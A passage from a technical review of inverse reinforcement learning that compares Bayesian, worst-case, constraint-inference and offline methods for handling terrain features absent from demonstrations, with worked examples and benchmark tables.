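| Version | Collisions | Times the safety driver stepped in | Average speed |
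|---|---|---|---|
| Learned cost, average | 2 | 2 | 4.79 m/s |
| Learned cost, worst part of the range | 0 | 1 | 4.49 m/s |
| Hand-designed cost with learned coefficients | 1 | 1 | 5.23 m/s |
| Smaller network, not trained to fill gaps in the map | 1 | 4 | 4.33 m/s |

With counts this small, one more collision would change the ranking, but the cones show the mechanism clearly. The hand-designed cost failed for a different reason. The network that reconstructs the terrain did not represent the cones properly, so the formula had little information about them. Caution reduced the average speed by about 6%, even though the vehicle was allowed to accept more risk whenever it slowed down. This allowance was meant to keep it from getting stuck in front of tall grass.

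The cautious version avoided the cones because the network happened to give them a wide range of costs. Training does not require it to do this for unfamiliar objects. If the network had given the cones a narrow range of low costs, the vehicle would have driven into them even when planning for the worst part of that range.

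## Uncertainty about the missing weight and risk-averse planning

The vehicle that steered round the cones had a range of possible penalties for every cell, whereas the maximum entropy baseline had one number per terrain. A range is useful because a planner can take its worst values into account. Bayesian IRL, which RABRL applied to its 64 candidate rewards, is the standard way to obtain such a range. However, if a feature is absent from the demonstrations, the posterior over its weight is usually the same as the prior.

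### The posterior for mud is the prior

Suppose the prior treats the mud weight as independent of the other two. The likelihood of m demonstrations is exp(m·L(w)), and L does not depend on the mud weight, so

P(w | data) ∝ [exp(m·L(w)) · P(w(asphalt), w(grass))] · P(w(mud))

The bracketed term depends only on the asphalt and grass weights. The mud weight appears only in the last factor, so its distribution is the same after training as before, no matter how many drives the person makes.

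Ramachandran and Amir were the first to treat IRL this way, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007). When the designer has no other information, they suggest drawing each state's reward independently from the same prior. Their options include a uniform distribution between two limits, a Gaussian, and a Laplacian, which suits problems where most rewards are negligible. All three have a mean of zero.

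If the robot maximises expected reward, only the mean of the missing weight affects its plan. For a fixed policy, the value of a state is a sum of rewards, each multiplied by the expected discounted number of visits to its state, so the average value is the same sum with average rewards. Ramachandran and Amir use this to prove that the policy with the best average performance is the optimal policy for the posterior mean. A mud weight with a standard deviation of 1 therefore leads to the same plan as one with the same mean and a standard deviation of 100.

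The mean of the mud weight stays at zero under any of those three priors, and the robot still drives into the mud on the earlier test map. Bayesian inference has replaced an arbitrary initial weight with a chosen prior mean.

A prior that links rewards to each other is the exception. For adventure games, Ramachandran and Amir describe each state by yes-or-no facts, such as whether the player has the key, and use the Ising model from physics as a prior that couples the rewards of neighbouring states. Evidence about one state's reward then changes the distribution over its neighbours' rewards. The designer still has to choose the strength of the coupling, just as the engineer in the yard had to choose a correlation between mud and grass.

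### Averaging over every compatible reward

If the result depends on the prior, a neutral prior would be attractive. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, by Filippo Lazzati and Alberto Maria Metelli, proves that a uniform prior over rewards between −1 and 1 isn't neutral, because it can make one policy more probable than another before any data arrive. The paper instead uses a uniform prior over a differently shaped set of rewards, chosen so that every deterministic policy is equally probable in the training environment.

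If the demonstrator always acts optimally, the centroid of this set, the average of all the compatible rewards, assigns a reward of 1 to the demonstrated action in each visited state and 0 to every other action there. In an unvisited state, every action has a reward of 1/A, where A is the number of actions, because each is equally likely to be the one the demonstrator would have taken. In grids with five actions, a step in an unvisited state has a reward of 0.2, which is less than for repeating a demonstrated action and more than for departing from one.

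Lazzati and Metelli derive similar formulas for demonstrators who sometimes make mistakes. In these formulas, the reward depends on the logarithm of how often the demonstrator took each action. The formulas assume that the demonstrator reaches every state. When the recordings miss a state, the program has no frequency to use, so it substitutes a preset minimum, which gives that state the lowest reward the method can assign. The same unseen state therefore ranks in the middle under one model of the demonstrator and at the bottom under the others, although the recordings contain nothing about it.

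They consider averaging a sensible compromise, because picking any one compatible reward is too optimistic and preparing for the worst one can be too conservative. Worst-case planning also needs a limit on how bad rewards can be. Without one, Lazzati and Metelli point out, every policy has infinite worst-case loss, so the planner has no basis for choosing among them.

### Subtracting the uncertainty

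Risk-averse planning uses the spread of the posterior as well as its mean. Bajgar and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid in which the learner knows every reward almost exactly, except for one tile between the starting cell and the goal. The prior for that tile has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 10. The learner sees one demonstration, which is consistent with either crossing the tile or going around it. Their method, Q-based Variational IRL (QVIRL), then approximates the distribution of each action's long-run value and derives the posterior over rewards from it.

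A planner that uses the posterior mean crosses the tile, because crossing is worth 8.0 and going around is worth 5.2. If it instead subtracts two standard deviations from the mean, the value of crossing drops to 2.7, so the planner goes around.

The demonstrator could have walked over the tile, so the demonstrated moves ruled out some of its possible rewards. The drop from 8.0 to 2.7 implies that this reduced the tile's standard deviation from 10 to roughly 3. Mud was never available in the yard, so its standard deviation would have stayed at the prior value. In the grid, an unchanged standard deviation of 10 would have lowered the value of crossing by at least 16 instead of 5.3.

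For an absent feature, the cautious weight is μ − kσ, where μ is the prior mean, σ is the prior standard deviation and k is the number of standard deviations to subtract. The designer chooses all three, and the demonstrations don't affect them. The advantage is that their exact values may matter less than the exact value of an initial weight does. If the grass weight is known to be −0.338 and the prior for mud has a mean of zero, subtracting two standard deviations keeps the robot out of the mud for any σ above 0.17.

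### Treating a written reward as evidence

The best-known proposal for such caution starts from a hand-written reward instead of demonstrations. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer who expects a robot to cross lawns and dirt paths. The engineer writes a reward that works well on those surfaces, but the robot later encounters lava. A robot that takes the reward literally acts on whatever value the reward assigns to lava. Inverse reward design instead treats the written reward as evidence about what the engineer wanted, and the strength of that evidence depends on where the engineer tested it.

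The calculation begins with the written weights w̃ and the training environment. A robot that plans with w̃ there produces some expected feature counts, φ̃. If the engineer's true weights are w, this behaviour is worth w·φ̃ to the engineer. The observation model assumes that engineers tend to write rewards that lead to valuable behaviour in training:

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β·w·φ̃)

A large β describes an engineer who nearly always writes a good reward for the training environment, and β = 0 describes one who writes rewards at random. Bayes' rule turns this around:

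P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β·w·φ̃) / Z̃(w)

Z̃(w) is the sum, or integral, of the exponential over every reward that the engineer could have written. Computing it exactly would mean solving a planning problem for each of those rewards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two shortcuts. One takes a random sample of possible written rewards. The other replaces Z̃(w) with Z(w)^β, where Z(w) is the sum over trajectories from maximum entropy IRL. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of the posterior is then

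ln P(w) + β·(w·φ̃ − ln Z(w))

Ordinary Bayesian IRL would give the same result for β demonstrations with average feature counts φ̃. The program computes how a robot with the written reward would behave in training, treats that behaviour as β expert demonstrations, and runs IRL on them.

The proof for mud therefore also applies to lava. In a training environment without lava, no written reward can lead the robot to any, so the lava weight drops out of the likelihood and its posterior equals its prior. The method is designed to do this, so that the robot doesn't treat an accidental zero as intended. But it also discards deliberate weights. If an engineer foresaw lava and gave it a weight of −100, but tested only on grass and dirt, that penalty would be ignored, because the observation model depends only on behaviour in training. The collision weight of −10 that Huang and colleagues set by hand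 would count only because their simulated trajectories included crashes.

The last step is planning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that maximising the average reward would throw away the uncertainty they had worked to compute. They draw a set of weight vectors from the posterior and plan for the worst of them, in one of two ways:

- Trajectory by trajectory: choose the ξ that maximises the minimum over i of wᵢ·φ(ξ), so that one weight vector has to account for the whole route.
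- Step by step: choose the ξ that maximises the sum over its states of the minimum over i of wᵢ·φ(s), so that each state can have a different worst weight vector.

Suppose one sampled vector gives grass −3 and mud 0, and another gives grass 0 and mud −3. A route with one cell of each scores −3 if the planner uses the worst vector for the whole route, but −6 if it uses the worst vector for each step. The step-by-step version is more pessimistic than any single reward in the sample, yet it was substantially more robust in preliminary tests. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that this is because they had only a limited sample. The step-by-step version needs each terrain to be bad under at least one sampled vector, whereas the whole-route version needs a single vector that is bad for every terrain.

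A programmer who draws more samples to improve accuracy also makes the robot more cautious. If the mud weight has a Gaussian distribution, the worst of 10 samples lies on average about 1.5 standard deviations below the mean, the worst of 100 about 2.5, and the worst of 1,000 about 3.2.

### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a simulated grid where a robot has to reach a target quickly, prefer dirt to grass and avoid lava. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. They measured failure as the share of runs in which the robot touched lava.

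In the first test, the robot had a separate feature for each terrain, including lava, and the written reward was chosen at random. The literal robot often had no reason to avoid lava and could drive straight through it. The cautious robot's posterior included some weight vectors that gave lava a very low reward, so it went around.

The second test used inseparable features. Two sensors each classified cells as grass, dirt or target, and their readings always matched in training. At test time, the first sensor classified lava as grass, and the second classified it as the target. A robot that relied only on the second sensor would head for the lava if it was closer than the real target. Inverse reward design gave equal probability to a reward based on the first sensor, and worst-case planning led the robot to the real target, which both sensors classified correctly.

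Both tests gave the robot convenient features. In a harder version, each cell produced 50 numbers, drawn from a Gaussian distribution that depended on the terrain, and none of the 50 was a lava indicator. The engineer wanted rewards of +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and forgot about lava. One way to write this reward was to fit a linear function from the 50 numbers to the intended rewards, using 1,000 examples of the three familiar terrains. The cautious robot still avoided lava about as well as in the simple tests. Lava presumably differed from the familiar terrains in ways that the training maps left largely unconstrained, so some plausible weight vectors gave it a low reward.

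The other way was to train a classifier to label each cell as grass, dirt or target, and to attach the rewards to the labels. Every method did much worse with these features. The classifier had no label for lava, so there was a good chance it would label at least one lava cell a target, which then attracted the literal robot. Inverse reward design did worse because the training behaviour came from planning with the labels, which are not a linear function of the 50 numbers. The program had to find a linear reward that imitated this behaviour while also estimating its own uncertainty.

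Lavaland shows that a robot with a suitable posterior and a pessimistic planner can avoid a hazard nobody mentioned. It can't show whether the benefits of this caution outweigh its drawbacks. Everything new on the test maps was lava, so avoiding novelty was always right. The measure also counted only contact with lava, so a robot that never moved would have scored perfectly.

### Why caution needs a reference point

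Adding the same amount to the reward of every route never changes which route has the highest expected reward, but in worst-case planning it can change which route has the best worst case if the amount depends on the uncertain weights.

In the two-route example, suppose all three weights have independent Gaussian priors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the person makes a very large number of drives, nine in ten of them on route A. The data then fix 3·w(asphalt) − 2·w(grass) at 2.197, and the posterior means are again 0.507, −0.338 and 0. But (2, 3, 0) is still a flat direction, so the grass weight is uncertain too, with a standard deviation of 0.83.

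On the test map, the mean reward is −1.01 for three cells of grass and 0 for three cells of mud. The table below shows each mean minus two standard deviations, after a reference is subtracted from both routes.

| Reference | Cautious value of the grass route | Cautious value of the mud route | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −6.01 | −6.00 | Mud |
| Three cells of asphalt, the surface at the start | −4.20 | −8.38 | Grass |
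| The demonstrated counts from training | −3.98 | −8.16 | Grass |
| The mud route itself | −8.82 | 0 | Mud |

Without a reference, the cautious robot narrowly chooses the mud. Most of its uncertainty about grass concerns whether familiar surfaces in general have high or low rewards, and in the first row this counts against the grass route. Comparing both routes with familiar driving removes much of this shared uncertainty and makes mud look much riskier than grass. The last row matches Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' argument that if a programmer shifts the features so that one option has the value zero under every reward, a worst-case planner always takes that option unless another is better under every reward in the sample. The option with the value zero is usually an accidental result of how somebody encoded the features.

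They compared three reference points. Setting the value of the initial state to zero makes the robot tend to stay where it is when its uncertainty is high. Subtracting the average training counts makes it fall back on routes like those in training. Subtracting ln Z(w) turns each reward into the log-probability of the trajectory under the weight vector w. A route then scores badly if some plausible reward makes another route far better, so missing a possible benefit counts as a loss.

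The training counts worked best in a preliminary comparison by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. They think this is because a robot on the test maps could usually find a route much like the ones in training. They expect the right choice to depend on the situation, since a robot in completely unfamiliar terrain would have no such route.

### Between the average and the worst case

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, object that a planner that considers only the worst reward treats the world as an adversary. They propose a method called BROIL that lets the user set the balance. For a measure of performance ψ, it chooses the policy that maximises

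λ · E[ψ] + (1 − λ) · CVaR[ψ]

CVaR, or conditional value at risk, is the average over the worst part of the posterior, such as the worst 5%. With λ = 1 the planner uses the mean reward, and with λ = 0 it uses only the CVaR. Unlike the minimum of a sample, CVaR does not become steadily more pessimistic as the sample grows. For a finite set of states with known dynamics, the problem is a linear program, and a laptop can solve cases with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the objective to continuous states and unknown dynamics.

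Brown and colleagues ran one test without demonstrations. In it, a factory can either replace a machine's parts at a high cost or let the machine age, which is cheap on average but could be very expensive. The program never replaced the parts when it planned for the average, but when it planned for the worst 1% of the prior, it always replaced them on the oldest machines and sometimes on younger ones. This caution came entirely from the tail of the prior, which the researchers chose.

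A second test shows that the reference point matters in BROIL too. The map had white and red cells, both with unknown rewards. A single demonstration stayed on white cells and covered only part of the map, so red was an avoided feature whose reward remained very uncertain. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 reward functions from the posterior and used the same sample for two versions of ψ, the policy's total reward and that total minus the demonstrator's.

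With λ = 0, the most cautious setting, the first version took a shortcut through a red cell and the second avoided red completely, even though both used the same posterior. In the first version, white cells might also have low reward, so a short route limited the possible loss. In the second, subtracting the demonstrator's reward cancelled much of the uncertainty about white cells, so entering red looked riskier. This is the same correction as subtracting the training counts in Lavaland. As λ rose, the second version became more likely to take the shortcut too.

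Brown and colleagues report that BROIL outperformed maximum entropy IRL and an older worst-case method. However, they judged every policy by its rewards under the posterior, which only BROIL optimises. The comparison shows that the optimisation works, but not that the posterior assigned suitable probabilities to the possible penalties for red.

### Cost maps that disagree

Computing a full posterior is usually too slow for a vehicle that builds a new map as it drives. Triest, Guaman Castro and colleagues instead trained 16 neural networks by maximum entropy IRL on about an hour of off-road driving (*Learning Risk-Aware Costmaps via Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Off-Road Navigation*, 2023). Each network predicts a cost for every cell around the vehicle. Where the networks disagree, the planner can use the average cost, the average of the highest predictions, or the average of the lowest.

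They drove a full-size all-terrain vehicle over a 1.6-kilometre course with each setting and with a conventional map that treats tall objects as obstacles. A safety driver took over whenever the vehicle was about to hit something or missed a waypoint.

| Cost map | Interventions | Distance driven autonomously | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional obstacle map | 7 | 1,465 m | 3.21 m/s |
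| Learned, lowest predictions | 4 | 1,482 m | 3.25 m/s |
| Learned, average | 3 | 1,498 m | 3.29 m/s |
| Learned, highest predictions | 4 | 1,592 m | 3.14 m/s |

The vehicle needed fewer interventions with the learned maps than with the conventional one. The level of caution made no clear difference to the number of interventions, but it did change the route. On the cautious setting, the vehicle went the longer way around a patch of grass about 25 centimetres high, which it drove through on the average setting. On the boldest setting, it cut through taller grass. Triest and colleagues conclude that choosing the right level of risk is still an open problem, and suggest that it should depend on speed, surroundings and the operator's preference. *TravSUITE* later made it depend on speed.

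Disagreement between networks is also a weak guide to uncertainty about absent features. When Triest and colleagues replaced the networks with linear cost functions, the risk setting hardly changed the maps. This is expected for weights that the demonstrations determine, because training brings them to nearly the same values in every copy. But in a linear model, a feature absent from the demonstrations keeps its initial weight. If mud is absent and all 16 copies start with a mud weight of zero, the weight stays at zero in every copy, and the most cautious setting makes no difference. If the copies start from random values, their disagreement about mud is only the spread of those initial values.

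Neural networks may disagree more about an unfamiliar object, but as with the traffic cones, nothing in the training guarantees it.

### What caution costs

The main objection to all these methods is that a robot that avoids whatever it does not recognise also avoids good things. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as readily as lava. They expected it would be better to use the posterior to ask the designer about the uncertain cases.

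How much risk-averse planning hurts performance depends on the task. Brown and colleagues contrast a self-driving car that detects a strange object in the road with a vacuum cleaner that meets an unfamiliar pattern on the floor. The car should slow down or change lanes, but the vacuum cleaner risks little by crossing the pattern and would leave part of the floor dirty if it refused.

Bajgar and colleagues measured the reward lost to risk-averse planning in a setting where unseen places could be good. They generated 100 random grids of 64 cells, drew each cell's reward from a Gaussian distribution, and gave the learner five demonstrations of five steps each. The demonstrations therefore left at least 39 cells in each grid unvisited, though the demonstrator could have reached many of them. They compared QVIRL with AVRIL, the approximate method that gave overconfident results earlier, and with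 ValueWalk, a slower sampling method that served as the reference. Each method produced one policy for the mean reward and another for the worst 10% of its posterior.

In the table, a random policy scores 0 and the best policy scores 100, both under the true reward. The last two columns use ValueWalk's posterior for every method, and their values can exceed 100 because the true reward sets the scale.

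| Policy | True reward | Average over the posterior | Worst 10% of the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, mean | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk, cautious | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, mean | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, cautious | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL, mean | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL, cautious | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |
| Best policy for the true reward | 100.0 | 64.0 | −4.1 |

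With QVIRL, caution lowered the true reward from 70.8 to 66.9, although the standard errors are about 2 points, so the exact loss is uncertain. It also lowered the average posterior reward by 17 points, while improving the worst 10% by less than one point. With ValueWalk, caution caused no measurable loss in true reward and improved the worst 10% by about two points. Bajgar and colleagues think that QVIRL approximates the tails of the posterior less well than its mean, and a cautious planner depends on the tails. With AVRIL, by contrast, caution raised the true reward from worse than random to 36.7, since relying less on a posterior mean can help when the mean is that misleading.

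The last row is the strongest evidence for the objection. The policy that is actually best scores −4.1 in the worst 10% of the posterior, because it passes through cells that the demonstrations provide little information about. A planner that requires a good worst-case score would reject it.

These grids were also a fair test of planning by the mean, since the researchers drew the true rewards from the same distribution that the learners used as their prior. If the prior is right and only average reward matters, no plan can do better on average than planning by the mean. Caution is justified only if the prior may be wrong or if the average doesn't capture some losses, such as a robot that sinks into a swamp and can't be recovered. Both reasons apply to the yard. A Gaussian prior centred on zero makes mud equally likely to be wonderful or terrible, which few engineers would believe about an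 unknown surface.

An engineer could put that belief into the prior directly. With one absent feature and a fixed reference, planning for the mean minus two standard deviations gives the same routes as lowering the prior mean by two standard deviations and planning for the mean. But with the cautious planner, one setting covers every unfamiliar feature on the list, so the engineer need not choose a penalty for each. That setting also penalizes harmless features. If a new site is mostly gravel and gravel was absent from training, the robot will treat the whole site as dangerous, and with the initial state as its reference, it might not leave the gate.

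## Assuming the worst about whatever was not demonstrated

The cautious planners in the previous section need a probability distribution over rewards, which the designer has to supply for any feature absent from the demonstrations. Some methods need no such distribution and instead forbid or penalise behaviour that the demonstrations do not support. How a method defines support determines whether it protects a robot from mud, which was absent from the demonstrations, or only from grass, which the driver avoided.

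### Forbidding what the demonstrator could have used

Constraint inference is a way to find rules that the demonstrator obeyed, such as "never drive on grass". Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a known reward, which can be as simple as a penalty for distance. They use the maximum entropy model to predict how someone with that reward would move. If the predictions often include something that no demonstration includes, they infer that a rule forbids it.

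The calculation comes straight from the likelihood. A constraint C removes some trajectories from the model, and the others keep their relative probabilities. If the removed trajectories had a total probability of P(C), the sum over trajectories shrinks from Z to (1 − P(C))·Z. As long as no demonstration breaks the constraint, the average log-likelihood rises by

−ln(1 − P(C))

The best constraint is therefore the one that removes the most predicted probability without ruling out a demonstration. Scobee and Sastry add constraints one at a time and stop when the next one would improve the fit by no more than a threshold. At their preferred threshold of 0.1, each new constraint must remove more than about 9.5% of the probability in the current model.

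Suppose the known reward in the yard is −1 per cell, whatever the surface, and the person takes the road on all 25 drives. The model gives the road a probability of only 2.8%, because the other three routes are shorter. Forbidding grass rules out those routes and raises the average log-likelihood by 3.6. On the same data, maximum entropy IRL would keep lowering the grass weight forever, approaching the limit that the constraint reaches in one step.

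No trajectory in the yard contains mud, so forbidding mud removes no trajectories. P(C) is therefore zero, the improvement is zero, and the program never adds the constraint at any threshold. Constraint inference can only detect features that the demonstrator could have encountered but avoided.

The usual tie-breaking rule makes this worse. According to *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations, so these methods generally assume that the reward is known and look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the data. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an objective that explicitly penalizes the size of this set. A rule against mud would add to the penalty without helping to explain the demonstrations, so the program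 leaves mud permitted. The robot then follows the known reward, which in this example is the same for mud and asphalt.

A program can also miss a feature that was available in training. In one test by Scobee and Sastry, an agent crossed a 9 by 9 grid from the bottom left corner to the bottom right, and one of the real rules banned diagonal moves up and to the left. The program never found this rule, because an agent heading right would rarely make such a move even if it were allowed. On another task where the banned move is a shortcut, an agent relying on the learned rules would make it.

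The opposite mistake happens when the program may forbid any combination of states and actions, because the best fit then forbids everything that nobody demonstrated. The threshold only partly prevents this. Scobee and Sastry recorded 16 volunteers walking round an obstacle on the floor, and took the known reward from earlier walks without the obstacle. Their program found the middle of the obstacle but also forbade three harmless cells. In their simulations, false rules became rarer with more demonstrations and more common with a lower threshold.

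*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that the reward is known. Its method sorts unlabelled demonstrations into groups with different preferences, learns reward weights for each group, and looks for constraints that all groups share. In a 6 by 6 grid, ten demonstrations from an agent that liked grass and ten from one that liked rocks were enough for the method to mark the water cells as forbidden. It also forbade ordinary cells that neither agent had any reason to enter. The constraints are lists of cells, so even the correct ones do not apply to water on another map.

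Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, make a good case for constraint inference over ordinary IRL. They argue that IRL does not distinguish states that a rule forbids from states that merely earn little. Knowing the reward makes this possible, because people can be expected to skip unrewarding states even without a rule. But a state that did not exist in training fits neither category. In their method, each feature has a cost, which rises when the robot's current policy uses the feature more than the demonstrators did. If the features are fixed and the method allows no mismatch between the two, a feature absent from training keeps its initial cost.

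### Permitting only mixtures of safe behaviour

In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023) present CoCoRL, a method that permits a policy only if the demonstrations prove that it is safe.

The demonstrators may pursue different goals, which the program does not know, but they all obey the same limits. Each limit j caps the expected total of some cost at ξⱼ, and each cost is a weighted sum of the features with unknown weights vⱼ. Write f(π) for the expected feature counts of a policy π (discounted, in their version). Now take a new policy whose counts are a mixture of the demonstrated ones, f(π) = Σ pᵢ·f(πᵢ), where the shares pᵢ are never negative and sum to one. For every limit,

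vⱼ·f(π) = Σ pᵢ·(vⱼ·f(πᵢ)) ≤ Σ pᵢ·ξⱼ = ξⱼ

The new policy, a mixture of the demonstrated ones, is therefore safe, even though the program is given neither the costs nor the caps. The feature counts of all such mixtures form the convex hull of the demonstrated counts.

Suppose three demonstrators in the yard show that the road, the northern shortcut and the lawn are each safe. A policy that averages 3 cells of asphalt and 1.5 of grass matches an equal mixture of the road and the lawn, so CoCoRL permits it. Every mixture of the demonstrations has a mud count of zero, so any policy that touches mud lies outside the hull. The same is true of any other feature the demonstrators avoided. If green and soft always had the same count in the demonstrations, they have the same count everywhere in the hull, so a drive over firm green decking also falls outside it. The rule covers these cases only if the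 feature is on the list.

Nobody can safely enlarge the permitted set without further assumptions. The faces of the hull are linear limits, and the demonstrators might have been obeying those limits. Lindner and colleagues prove that for any policy outside the hull, some choice of goals and limits makes all the demonstrations optimal and that policy unsafe. For a policy that uses mud, "no mud" is such a limit.

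The CoCoRL paper also works out which policies must be unsafe, assuming that the demonstrators were optimal and not indifferent among the demonstrated policies. If a policy would have been better than a demonstrated one under every goal that explains the demonstration, the demonstrator must have avoided it because it was unsafe. The feature counts of these policies lie beyond a demonstrated point, in directions built from differences between demonstrations. Those differences contain no mud, so a policy that uses mud is never in the unsafe set either. CoCoRL rejects that policy because its safety is unknown, but it rejects some policies that use only familiar features because they are known to be unsafe. A plain reward penalty would not distinguish between these two cases.

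A drawback of the rule is that it also excludes familiar features in unfamiliar amounts. A drive over ten cells of asphalt lies outside the yard's hull, because no mixture of the demonstrated drives has more than six. Excluding it may be reasonable, since the demonstrators may have been obeying a limit on distance. As people with more varied goals contribute demonstrations, the hull grows towards the full set of safe policies, but only for the training environment. The yard has no mud, so more drives there would not extend the hull to policies that cross it.

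Lindner and colleagues tested CoCoRL in a simulation of a four-way junction. It learned from cars turning left and right, then had to drive straight on. The features included indicators for crashing and for leaving the road, so any policy expected to crash lay outside the hull of the crash-free demonstrations. CoCoRL stayed safe in this test, even when the surrounding drivers changed from very defensive to very aggressive. It needed about 200 demonstrations to earn high rewards. When the optimiser found no permitted policy, the car stopped before the junction and stayed there, which was safe but earned no reward.

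The IRL methods in the same tests usually avoided crashes but violated speed limits and safe distances when these conflicted with the reward. They broke the rules much more often on a new task, probably because a penalty large enough for the old reward was too small for the new one. Limits and rewards also differ more fundamentally. If a limit allows crossing grass on half of all trips, the best policy may have to choose at random, but an ordinary reward always has an optimal policy that doesn't choose at random.

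The proof requires exact equality in directions that the demonstrations do not span, but the implementation allows a small deviation ε. A robot could therefore have an expected mud count of up to ε instead of exactly zero.

### Penalising what the world model cannot predict

Offline IRL learns only from recordings, so the program has to estimate how the world responds to actions. It uses this estimate, called a world model, to simulate the robot's behaviour. The recordings usually include a small set from experts and a larger set from less skilled controllers.

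Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *CLARE*, use the name reward extrapolation error for a learned reward that misleads the agent in places the data do not cover. CLARE alternates between improving a policy in the world model and adjusting the reward r to reduce

K·E_model[r] − E_expert[r] − E_all[b·r] + K·ψ(r)

The first term lowers the reward wherever the current policy goes in simulation. The next two raise it at the expert's states and at recorded states in general, with a weight b for each state and action. K is a normalising constant, and ψ discourages extreme rewards. If b is zero everywhere, the objective is that of maximum entropy IRL with a penalty on the reward.

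Suppose mud has its own reward weight and no recording contains mud. The expert and data terms are then zero for mud, and the first term is zero too unless the world model generates mud. A model that only counts recorded transitions cannot generate it. A neural network might, since its simulations can drift into states that nobody recorded, and CLARE would lower the reward of mud only if that happened. CLARE is therefore better suited to places just beyond the recordings than to a terrain that the model never produces.

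Yue and colleagues bound how much worse the learned policy can be than the expert. The bound adds up the world model's error along the policy's path, the mismatch between the policy's visits and the expert's, and the sampling error in the expert data. With a discount factor of 0.99, the model error counts 99 times as heavily as the mismatch. This weighting explains the method's caution about poorly recorded states. But like the guarantee for feature matching, the bound covers a policy only in the environment that produced the recordings.

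Zeng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, put the caution into the planner. Their method, Offline ML-IRL, chooses reward parameters θ to maximise the likelihood of the expert's actions,

E_expert[Σ γᵗ ln π(aₜ | sₜ)]

where π is the policy that maximises, in the world model,

E_model[Σ γᵗ (r(sₜ, aₜ) + U(sₜ, aₜ) + H(π(·|sₜ)))]

H is the entropy of the policy's next action. U is zero or negative, and it falls as the world model's predictions of what an action will do become less certain. In the experiments, several neural networks each predicted the next state with a margin of error, and U was based on the largest margin.

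The gradient for the reward is again a demonstrated total minus an expected total, so a separate mud weight stays where it started if neither total contains mud. Then only U protects against mud, and U measures whether the program can predict what will happen in mud, not whether mud is bad. The penalty is small if the networks wrongly predict that mud behaves like asphalt, and also if a careless driver's recordings show exactly how the robot sinks. In the second case, though, the world model can simulate mud, so the expert's avoidance of it can lower its weight, even though nobody endorses the driving in those recordings.

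A reward learned with this penalty is also risky to use without it. In the two-route example, nine drives in ten on asphalt gave weights of 0.507 for asphalt and −0.338 for grass. Suppose the world model has seen so little grass that the penalty U is −2 per grass cell. The penalty alone then keeps the planner off the grass almost entirely, more than the person did, so training has to make grass more attractive. Starting from zero, the weights finish at −0.416 for asphalt and +0.277 for grass. They fit the drives perfectly when combined with U, but without it they favour the grass route by about six to one. Zeng and colleagues' statistical guarantee doesn't prevent this, because it concerns how well the reward and the penalty together predict the expert.

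That guarantee requires the recordings to cover only the states and actions that the expert uses, not the whole environment. With enough data on those states and actions, and a reward that is linear in the features, the method gets close to the highest achievable likelihood.

The main benchmark used three simulated robots and 5,000 expert demonstrations. Zeng and colleagues trained the world model on recordings of a moderately skilled controller ("medium"), on recordings from that controller's training history ("replay"), or on a mixture that included expert recordings ("expert"). The table lists the scores in that order, as percentages of the expert's score. Action copying and ValueDICE, which learns a policy without a reward, used only the expert demonstrations.

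| Robot | Offline ML-IRL | CLARE | Copying actions | ValueDICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 70 / 87 / 95 | 86 / 82 / 95 | 80 | 88 |
| HalfCheetah | 63 / 76 / 92 | 7 / 4 / 5 | 37 | 9 |
| Walker2d | 74 / 74 / 78 | 4 / 5 / 18 | 43 | 59 |

Offline ML-IRL had the best score in six of the nine cases and came last in one, Hopper with medium data. Zeng and colleagues say CLARE scored low because it learns to match a blend of all the data, including the less skilled recordings, and so fails to imitate the expert when expert data are a small share. Yue and colleagues had reported large gains for CLARE in their own tests, especially with small datasets, so the ranking probably depends on the mix of data.

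Good scores here show that caution helps when recordings are limited. They are weak evidence about features absent from the recordings, because each robot was tested in the simulator that had produced its data. Zeng and colleagues reused a learned reward on a different set of recordings and got similar scores, but the robot was the same and the planner again penalised uncertainty.

### Pessimistic maximum likelihood

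*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) adds a penalty to the maximum-likelihood estimate. The paper mainly studies preference comparisons, in which a person chooses between two options, and extends the results to maximum entropy IRL. In both cases, the reward is linear in the features, and the probability of a choice is proportional to the exponential of its reward.

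Everything depends on a matrix Σ that records which feature differences the data have tested. For comparisons, Σ is the average of (φ₁ − φ₀)(φ₁ − φ₀)ᵀ over the pairs of options. For maximum entropy IRL, the average runs over all pairs of possible trajectories. If ŵ is the estimated weight vector, the method chooses the behaviour with the highest value of

ŵ·(φ − ν) − β·√((φ − ν)ᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹(φ − ν))

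Here φ is the behaviour's expected feature count, ν is a reference vector, β controls the degree of pessimism, and λ is a small positive number that makes the matrix invertible. The formula gives the lowest value of w·(φ − ν) over all weight vectors w within distance β of the estimate, where distance counts for more in directions the data covers well.

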